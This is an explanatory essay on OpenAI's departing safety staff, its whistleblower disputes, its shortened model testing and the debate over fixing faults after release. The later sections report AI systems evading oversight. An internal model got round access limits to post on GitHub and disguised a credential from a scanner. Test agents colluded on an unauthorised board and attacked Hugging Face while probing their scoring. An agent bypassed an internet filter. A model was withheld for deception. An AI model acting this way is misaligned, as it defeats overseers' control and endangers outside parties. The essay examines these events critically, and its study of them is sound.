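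A reader of *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post about the release, suspected that OpenAI might have left out its best-known safety researchers. The reader had no direct evidence for this. But people still under the old terms couldn't have reported it, so the lack of complaints was weak evidence that OpenAI had released everyone.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said of OpenAI and AGI, "They are recklessly racing to be the first there," in an interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

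The letter asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns in public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
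- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle in May. The fourth is a much bigger demand, because it would let employees publish company secrets if they judged that the internal process had failed. An employer could reasonably object that one mistaken employee might reveal technical details to competitors or to people who would misuse them. The signatories tried to meet this objection by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated.

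OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees and a safety and security committee. The hotline partly meets the second principle, but the company runs it, so it does not give staff the access to an independent organisation that the letter requested. OpenAI did not accept the fourth principle in its reply.

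### The securities complaint and the senators' questions

In a letter to the head of the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which became public in July 2024, unnamed whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities. They said the company had banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC, required its consent before staff disclosed confidential information, and made staff give up whistleblower rewards. The SEC pays these rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties, and its rules forbid companies from hindering people from contacting the agency.

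The complaint covered several kinds of agreement, and the 2024 exit release supports only part of it. In paragraph 5, OpenAI stated that nothing in the release prevented an employee from giving information to "any state or federal agency". This undercuts the first two allegations as applied to this release. An anxious reader could still have hesitated, because paragraph 12 banned the disclosure of company information without the chief operating officer's written consent and didn't repeat the exception.

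The allegation about rewards has firmer support. In paragraph 5, the employee waived any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. Paragraph 20 has a similar waiver, limited to recovery "from OpenAI". The company's lawyers could argue that neither waiver covers SEC rewards, because the SEC pays them from its own fund. But an employee with seven days to sign might easily have concluded that reporting to the SEC would bring no reward.

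Such clauses can break the SEC's rules even when they leave people free to report. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said in response to the complaint that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

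On July 22, the five senators who asked about the compute pledge also asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other provisions that could penalise employees for raising concerns in public. In the same letter that restated the compute pledge, OpenAI answered by pointing to the changes it had made in May. Altman wrote on August 1 that the company had "voided" the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that allowed it to cancel vested equity.

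This assurance was stronger than his first. In May he had promised that OpenAI would not use its power to cancel equity, but he now said that the power no longer existed. He did not mention tender offers, the other means of pressure that Vox had uncovered.

### How the agreements affect other evidence

Before May 2024, a former employee's silence was almost no evidence of what they thought of OpenAI. William Saunders, for example, left the Superalignment team in February 2024, posted a note about his work there and answered "no comment" when someone asked why he had quit, but he later compared the company to the Titanic.

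Some people leave quietly because they have found a better job or are tired, so a quiet departure isn't always a suppressed complaint. Praise is slightly more informative than silence, because the release banned criticism but didn't require compliments. Sutskever, for example, chose to say he was confident that OpenAI's AGI would be safe. But a person with a lot of equity at stake had good reason to leave on friendly terms.

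The agreements also influenced who spoke first. People with no vested equity had the least to lose financially by criticising OpenAI. One participant in the *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* discussion, for example, had left before any of theirs vested. Others had to be willing to risk a large loss, as Kokotajlo was. The early critics were therefore not a representative sample of former staff. Once OpenAI lifted the threat, more people could speak at less financial risk, so part of the increase in public criticism after May 2024 may reflect freer speech rather than worse conduct by the company.

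Confidentiality still limits what former employees can reveal. OpenAI's exit release kept in force the agreement that employees signed on joining, and it defined confidential information broadly enough to include "strategies, forecasts", policies, staffing and practices. A former researcher can now say that leaders neglected safety, but may be unable to publish the budget or test result behind that view. In simeon_c's discussion, one participant defended ordinary confidentiality agreements as standard and reasonable, while another said that people often respond to the legal uncertainty by sharing almost nothing about the organisation.

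A vague accusation may therefore come from someone who has no details or from someone who isn't allowed to give them, and readers outside the company usually can't tell which. A legislator or court that can compel testimony is better placed to find out, and the release allowed disclosures that the law required.

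## Did product launches come before safety work?

Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" but named no product, so nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim. Two months later, the Washington Post published a detailed account of the launch of GPT-4o, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024, days before Leike resigned.

### One week for GPT-4o

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as helping people build bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. That October, Altman announced a team to do this work and said OpenAI aimed "to set a new high-water mark for quantitative, evidence-based work". GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework.

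Three people familiar with the tests told the Post, whose report the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the testers squeezed their evaluations into a week to meet it, although some employees complained. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and one of the three people complained that the leaders had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

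Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She added that the company had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He thought this was enough time to complete them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". Both sides therefore accept that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough.

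The representative also described preparations that make the week look less careless. The team held dry runs and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the team had the model. In April he and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

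This plan was a real safeguard, but it also suggests that the leaders were firmly committed to their launch date. After a bad result, OpenAI would still have launched in May, but with a different version.

The schedule's biggest weakness was probably how little time it left for thinking about the results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the leaders on whether to change anything. The preparedness team warned the group that it would have little time to do this. Hiring more evaluators allows more tests to be run in a week, but it doesn't help the advisers work out what a surprising result means.

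The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI could have cancelled it. The employees who complained also expected GPT-4o to pass the safety tests, but they were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. William Saunders, the former Superalignment researcher, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had left before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark supports the claim of a pattern but not the account of this launch.

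The Post's sources did not identify a danger that the hurried tests had missed. Outsiders had little chance of finding one themselves. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, said there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their internal policies. But Held promised that OpenAI would allow more time for the process in future, which people could check later.

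### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, nine months after Held's promise, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that the time had fallen from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one current tester, who called the change reckless.

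Some researchers inside OpenAI made a more serious allegation, that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons. A fast test can still be good, but a company that stops testing properly for a danger may miss it entirely.

When a journalist asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the latest version of the Preparedness Framework. A written policy doesn't show how long the testers actually had or how thorough they were.

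The comparison with GPT-4 may be somewhat unfair to OpenAI. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while many later releases were smaller upgrades, which may need less testing. Developers can also automate some of the testing. OpenAI has since used automated graders to score a model's answers in more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, which would take clinicians much longer. But automation helps less with finding faults that nobody has thought of yet, because the people looking for them need time with the model.

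The Financial Times report is hard to reconcile with what Held had said. GPT-4o's testers had a week, and she promised more time, but the newspaper reported that some later models got less than a week. Those durations come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI could refute the durations by publishing when it started and finished testing each model.

### Adler and the mental-health assurance

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 and explained why two months later in a post on X. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". He criticised the whole industry, since no company had solved alignment, and didn't accuse OpenAI of rushing a particular product.

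Altman himself suggested that a rival's success would speed up OpenAI's launches. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek made headlines in early 2025, he welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This doesn't establish that OpenAI cut its testing to launch sooner, although the report of shorter testing times appeared within a few months.

On October 14, 2025, Altman made a specific assurance that Adler could dispute. He announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults, which *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) described as part of an effort to treat adult users as adults. OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, but Altman wrote that "we have been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". *OpenAI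 Plans to Add Erotica to ChatGPT* (Romero, 2025) reproduced the post.

Adler answered in a New York Times essay, which DT Next later reprinted with changed wording as *Moral hazard*. In the spring of 2021 he led OpenAI's product safety team, which discovered that a customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to generate sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abduction. Either the player or the model might start one. OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate. Adler's team worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, and had no good way to manage the danger to people who were already struggling. He wrote that he didn't see erotica itself as the problem.

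Adler doubted Altman's assurance because Altman had offered little evidence for it and because OpenAI had overlooked a well-known risk that spring. The risk was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI had released, and then withdrawn, a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. According to Adler, the company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, although a test would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

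Adler asked OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety data. He also wanted figures from earlier periods, so readers could see whether the problem was getting better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), released shortly before on October 27, gave statistics on three kinds of distress.

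| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in responses that break OpenAI's guidelines, in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, previous GPT-5 model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
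| Automated test score, new GPT-5 model | 92% | 91% | 97% |

Adler complained that these statistics lacked historical comparisons. He was right about the user figures, because OpenAI didn't say how many users had shown signs of distress earlier. But OpenAI did compare the new model's behaviour with that of older models, which is more useful for judging Altman's claim. The number of distressed users could rise because ChatGPT attracted more vulnerable people, even if the model treated each of them better.

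The improvements are harder to interpret because OpenAI reported how far the rate of bad responses had fallen in real use, but not the rate itself. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but the first leaves ten times as many bad responses.

OpenAI explained in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that it had built the new automated tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The older model was therefore bound to score poorly, and the rise in scores from 27% to 92% does not show how much ordinary conversations improved. OpenAI warned that the error rates did not represent average use.

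The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence, because the clinicians were not on the company's staff. They compared more than 1,800 responses and preferred the new model by a wide margin, although any two of them agreed on a rating only 71% to 77% of the time. By their ratings, the new model still gave roughly half to three-fifths as many undesired responses to the hard cases as GPT-4o did. Altman's word "mitigate" was defensible, since it means to make something less severe, but his conclusion that OpenAI could safely relax the restrictions needed stronger support.

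Altman may have seen some of these results before he posted. The name of one model OpenAI tested includes the date October 3, which suggests that the improved version existed eleven days before his announcement. But the company published its figures only after he had asked the public to accept the conclusion. It also said it was adding emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, which supports Adler's point that the earlier tests had gaps.

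OpenAI planned to release the erotica feature in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI's advisers had warned that it could foster unhealthy emotional attachments, the same danger that had worried Adler's team in 2021. Engineers also struggled to stop the models from generating illegal material, and some investors thought the feature would earn too little to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

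OpenAI had intended to keep children out by using AI to estimate each user's age, but in internal tests the estimate was wrong for about 10% of users. We can't tell from this overall figure how many children would have got in. For example, if one user in ten were a child, a system that classed everyone as an adult would also be wrong for 10% of users.

Both sides can cite this episode in their favor. OpenAI postponed a product for reasons that included safety, which it would not have done if launches always came first. But Altman had announced the product as safe before his engineers could filter its output or reliably keep children away from it. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI still had no launch date.

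A year after Adler's essay, OpenAI promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, covering violence prevention "and other community safety issues" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has not listed the figures it will include, so it could leave out the comparisons that Adler wanted.

### Hitzig and advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on February 9, 2026, the week it began testing adverts in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. She had spent two years there helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, and had guided some of its early safety policies. Her essay is about the manipulation of users, so her resignation doesn't show whether OpenAI can keep advanced AI under human control.

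Tangermann recalled in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. The phrase leaves room for adverts if other sources of money fall short, and Tangermann put OpenAI's losses at billions of dollars every quarter. Altman had therefore not broken a promise, although people who heard him could reasonably have expected the company to try other things first.

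OpenAI promised to label the adverts clearly, place them below ChatGPT's answers and prevent them from influencing those answers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous* quotes a post in which OpenAI also wrote that it keeps conversations "private from advertisers" and never sells users' data to advertisers. These last two promises limit what advertisers can see, but by themselves they would not stop OpenAI from using a conversation to decide which advert to show.

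Hitzig doesn't oppose advertising in principle, and she expected the first adverts to follow the rules. In her essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she argued that later adverts probably would not, because advertising revenue would give OpenAI a strong incentive to override the rules. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they assumed it had nothing to sell them. An advertiser who could use this information, even indirectly, might influence people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect.

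OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Hitzig put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week, which would mean about 1.2 million people show these signs and might be especially easy to influence.

Her main evidence is Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later ended the votes and made private information public through changes it had presented as giving people more control. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds the example of Google, whose search adverts have become steadily more intrusive. These cases make her forecast plausible, but they concern other companies, and OpenAI could still place stricter limits on itself than they did.

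Hitzig also thought the erosion might have begun already. OpenAI's principles forbid it to pursue user engagement solely to earn more from adverts. She cited reports that the company was nevertheless trying to increase daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. Even if those reports are accurate, the word "solely" makes the rule difficult to break, because OpenAI could say it wanted more users for another reason.

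She proposed several ways to remove the temptation. Businesses that use AI for work people used to do could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else. OpenAI could keep the adverts but accept a board of independent experts and users' representatives, with binding power over how the company uses conversations. Or it could hand control of the data to a cooperative, like the Swiss organisation MIDATA, whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records. Each proposal would replace OpenAI's promise, which it can revise by itself, with a rule that others can enforce.

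Her forecast is fairly easy to test. An auditor could put the same questions to ChatGPT with adverts switched on and off and compare the answers. Anyone can check successive versions of the advertising rules for changes. Her forecast was wrong if, after several years of commercial pressure, adverts make no difference to the answers and the rules haven't loosened.

### Did the shorter schedules make the models less safe?

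An OpenAI representative confirmed that the company squeezed the GPT-4o tests into a week. The evidence for shorter testing times in 2025 is weaker because it comes from people the Financial Times did not name. The claim that the models became less safe as a result is an inference. Proving it would require finding a fault in a released model that the testers would have caught with more time.

The sycophantic version of ChatGPT comes closest. The fault affected people with delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the model. But if Adler is right that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, several more weeks of the existing tests might not have found the fault. The case is better evidence that OpenAI was testing for the wrong things. It would also be evidence of haste if emails or meeting notes showed that someone had proposed a sycophancy test and a manager had refused it to meet a launch date.

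Such records may come out in court. Eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states accuse the company of, among other things, rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* The states have yet to prove their allegations.

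OpenAI could help settle the question sooner by repeating the 2024 tests on GPT-4o without a deadline and publishing any change in the risk ratings. It could also include the testing dates in each model's safety report, so that researchers could check whether the models with the shortest tests later had the worst faults. They would need to allow for each model's capabilities, since more capable models can do more damage however long the company tests them.

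## Does fixing faults after release keep AI safe?

Even a generous testing schedule would leave some faults for users to find. OpenAI accepts this and uses iterative deployment to find and fix those faults after release. Whether this keeps people safe depends on how much damage a fault can do before OpenAI fixes it.

### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI first defended fixing faults after release as a lesson from experience. In June 2020 it began letting outside developers build on its language models. About two years later, it wrote that real use had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". People had often misused the models in ways other than those the company had feared most. Testing before release can miss such misuse because testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

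OpenAI makes the argument most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so a developer could prepare for each system by studying the one before it. "In the continuous world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety," it wrote.

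On this view, gradual release gives society time to adapt. A fault in a weak model does limited harm, and the developer can learn from it what to fix before a stronger model arrives. A company that kept its models in the laboratory might first discover the same fault in a far more capable system. Altman and Brockman had argued along these lines in their 2024 reply to Leike.

The argument depends on lessons from one model carrying over to the next, and OpenAI conceded that they may not, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, said that the method works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from the old ones (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its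 AI safety history*).

OpenAI's best recent evidence comes from a model it was using only internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model, built to work by itself for very long periods, behaved in ways the company's tests had missed. Staff told it to post some results only on an internal messaging service, but it got round the restrictions on outside access and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. On another task, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would miss it.

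OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a series of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were minor. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks.

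This is roughly how iterative deployment should work, but the replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after seeing these failures. OpenAI also didn't publish what share of bad actions the safeguards caught. In one of the "minor" misses, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop in its computing environment, and the command did nothing only because it timed out.

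The GitHub incident also shows why a test environment that contained earlier models may not contain a new one. The model searched for an hour before it found a gap, whereas earlier models had given up. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting out each time it tries. If it stops after five tries, it escapes in about 0.5% of runs. A model that is no cleverer but makes a thousand tries escapes in about 63%.

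### Brundage and the history of GPT-2

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. OpenAI was closing the team he led, which considered how the company and society should prepare for AGI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Brundage said "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" (a company that builds the most capable models) was ready for AGI. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

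That verdict is compatible with iterative deployment, since a company that learns as it goes can be unready today and ready later. Brundage thought the remaining gaps were substantial, but he treated whether the companies would be ready in time as a separate question. He worried that AI companies would cut corners because outsiders cannot easily verify how safe their systems are.

Brundage left on good terms. Altman had commented on a draft of his announcement, and OpenAI offered him funding and early access to models for his future work. He mainly wanted more freedom. He said the company's limits on what he could publish had become too strict, and Meyer reports that he thought people often dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype.

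He criticised OpenAI much more sharply the following March over what its safety statement said about GPT-2, a language model that the company announced in February 2019 and at first withheld from the public. OpenAI wrote that people who expect AGI to arrive suddenly will treat current systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it had taken this approach with GPT-2.

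Brundage, who had taken part in the decisions about GPT-2, called this account a rewriting of history. He said the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage. He also denied that any of the caution came from expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

OpenAI's actions in 2019 mostly support Brundage. According to Nolan, the company withheld the full model and its code because it feared misuse, and let selected news outlets try a demonstration version. It then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. OpenAI's 2025 statement also gives "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for the delay. A company can worry that people will misuse a text generator whether it expects AGI to arrive suddenly or gradually. Still, some staff may have privately expected a sudden jump, and Brundage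 was defending a decision he had helped to make.

OpenAI's passage also exists in two versions. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes one in which OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release the model". The version on OpenAI's website has "outsized" and "initially didn't release the model" instead. It isn't clear which came first, but "initially" makes the account more accurate, since OpenAI eventually released GPT-2.

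Brundage's "100% consistent" is a slight overstatement. OpenAI's 2019 and 2025 approaches both proceed in steps, but they differ when there is little evidence either way. In 2019, OpenAI waited before releasing the full model. In its 2025 statement, it treats release as one of the main ways to get that evidence.

He worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the passage presented concerns as alarmist and implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and that otherwise the company should "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous attitude for advanced AI. His reading is somewhat uncharitable to the rest of the statement, most of which he praised, because OpenAI also wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize". But GPT-2's harmlessness doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake, because the delay lasted only months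 and OpenAI couldn't have known the outcome in advance.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson criticised the practice of fixing faults after release in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had resigned that week after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most capable models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His job gave him a close view of what OpenAI knew about a model when it launched, but it also means he is criticising procedures he helped to write.

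Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than bad faith among his colleagues. "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," he wrote, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's staff had succeeded by betting confidently that larger models would be more intelligent, and he thought they brought the same confidence to safety. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing this attitude as "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

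Robinson says that learning by trial and error guarantees failures, because a company needs errors to learn from. Bot Mutiny quotes him as adding that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". Agents can break into another company's computers, which can do more harm than a chatbot misleading one person. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Robinson asked readers to imagine agents acting like ransomware gangs that never sleep and lock up hospitals. According to Business Today, he thinks AI could, in the most extreme case, threaten humanity's survival.

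Failures could become larger and still do less harm overall if fixes make them rare enough. Expected damage is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. In the invented example below, the damage from a single failure triples with each generation of models.

| Generation | Damage from one failure | Chance if fixes halve it each time | Expected damage | Chance if fixes cut it to a quarter each time | Expected damage |
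|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 5% | 15 |
| 3 | 900 | 5% | 45 | 1.25% | 11.3 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 2.5% | 67.5 | 0.31% | 8.4 |

If the fixes halve the chance of failure each time, the company gets better at safety with every generation, but the expected damage still more than triples. If they cut the chance to a quarter each time, the method works even though each failure is worse than the last. So even if Robinson is right that failures are getting worse, his conclusion depends on how quickly OpenAI makes them rarer. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to work that out.

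Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson extends his comparison with nuclear plants to busy airports, and wants slower, more deliberate planning as well as layers of backup. OpenAI said in 2025 that it already borrowed the layered approach from nuclear power and aerospace, stacking defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". Both sides therefore support layered defences, but they disagree about whether OpenAI's are good enough.

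Layered safeguards work well when their failures are unrelated. If three such safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, all three will fail together once in a million. But a persistent AI agent can search for a single route past all three, which nuclear fuel doesn't do, so the comparison may make AI look easier to contain than it is. Robinson's own example of aviation also leaves some room for trial and error, because the industry has learned a great deal from crashes. Regulators do, however, approve an airliner before it carries passengers.

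Robinson wants AI companies to "rely more on the safety expertise that already exists in other fields". They could start at once by hiring reactor and aviation engineers. He also says that before anyone creates systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers need "new science" to ensure that models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking". Developing that science would take much longer, and people would have to agree on how much evidence is enough. He thinks the pressure to take more care will have to come from outside the companies.

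He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. The firm may have influenced how he presented his case, but the incidents he cited were already public, so readers don't have to take his word for them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also promised tighter security in testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better monitoring.

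OpenAI recently held back a model after its own tests found a problem before any customer did. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim. It released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, which fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next".

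### Hugging Face and the September failure

The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case so far for OpenAI's method. The company was testing how well its agents could hack, and had supposedly isolated about 1,200 of them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. METR concluded that the agents that joined the attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

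OpenAI had failed to keep the agents apart and to confine them to the test, and it was slow to discover either failure. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Also on July 20, OpenAI published its account of the long-running internal model and wrote that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

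OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of this training on hold until August 28.

OpenAI's controls failed again on September 20. An agent in training got past a filter on internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't automatically shut the model down, which it was supposed to do, Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports. OpenAI stopped the training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. It has also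 notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International.

A defender of OpenAI can point to progress between the two incidents. In July the company took nine days to trace an attack by hundreds of agents. In September its monitoring triggered an alert, staff stopped the run, and the known harm was that one agent contacted a chatbot.

Robinson draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. About ten weeks after the attack, another agent got past OpenAI's restrictions, and the backup meant to work without a human failed. He wrote that a place where such things can happen is "no place to grow artificial minds" that could be smarter than people. The September agent did little damage partly because it was only trying to consult a chatbot. An agent with a more harmful aim could have used the same gap.

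Two incidents are too few to show a trend, and OpenAI's safeguards were not the only difference between them. Choosing between the two interpretations would require a longer record that includes near-misses.

The agents in both incidents were still in testing or training, so OpenAI could object that neither incident tests iterative deployment. But in July it had used a model in internal use as an example of the method. One of the method's main benefits is that the public can adapt to new systems, and the public had never seen these. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about risks from AI, had told Nolan in 2025 that gradual release could expose the world to harmful behaviour before a company had dealt with it. At Hugging Face this happened before any release.

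### Which failures can a company undo?

Learning from failure works only while the developer can notice a failure in time, stop the system and repair the damage. OpenAI had trouble with all three in 2026. It took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack, and its automatic shutdown failed in September.

The GitHub post shows that noticing a fault and stopping it may not be enough. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, which contained a better way of training a small language model, but people competing to train such a model in as few steps as possible had already seen it. OpenAI lists six successive record entries that cite the withdrawn post. No one was harmed, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back instructions for making a weapon.

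The same problem arises when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run it. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that developers should think about how malicious people could modify a model before they release its weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them or force anyone to install a fix.

Loss of control is the extreme case, because people would by definition no longer be able to correct the system. In the table above, a disaster counts as a large amount of damage that a low enough chance can offset. That reasoning suits failures a company can survive and learn from, but not a failure that would leave nobody in a position to build a safer fifth generation.

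OpenAI accepts that there is a limit to fixing faults after release, but places it in the future. In 2025 it wrote that it "may see scenarios where the model risks become unacceptable even relative to benefits". It would then work to reduce the risks, and might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed. By July 2026 OpenAI had added that pre-release testing must come with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The limit therefore moves as OpenAI's safeguards improve, and OpenAI itself judges when it has reached that limit.

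Robinson puts the limit at roughly the capability of today's systems, and applies it to creating more capable ones as well as releasing them. The July attack supports him about creating them, because restricting a release can't protect outsiders from damage a company's agents do during testing.

Each limit has a serious weakness. OpenAI may learn that it has gone too far only when something goes wrong, as happened with agents it wrongly believed were isolated. Robinson's limit could prevent the research he is asking for if scientists can learn how more capable models behave only by building them. He could answer that today's models already misbehave in enough unexplained ways to keep researchers busy.

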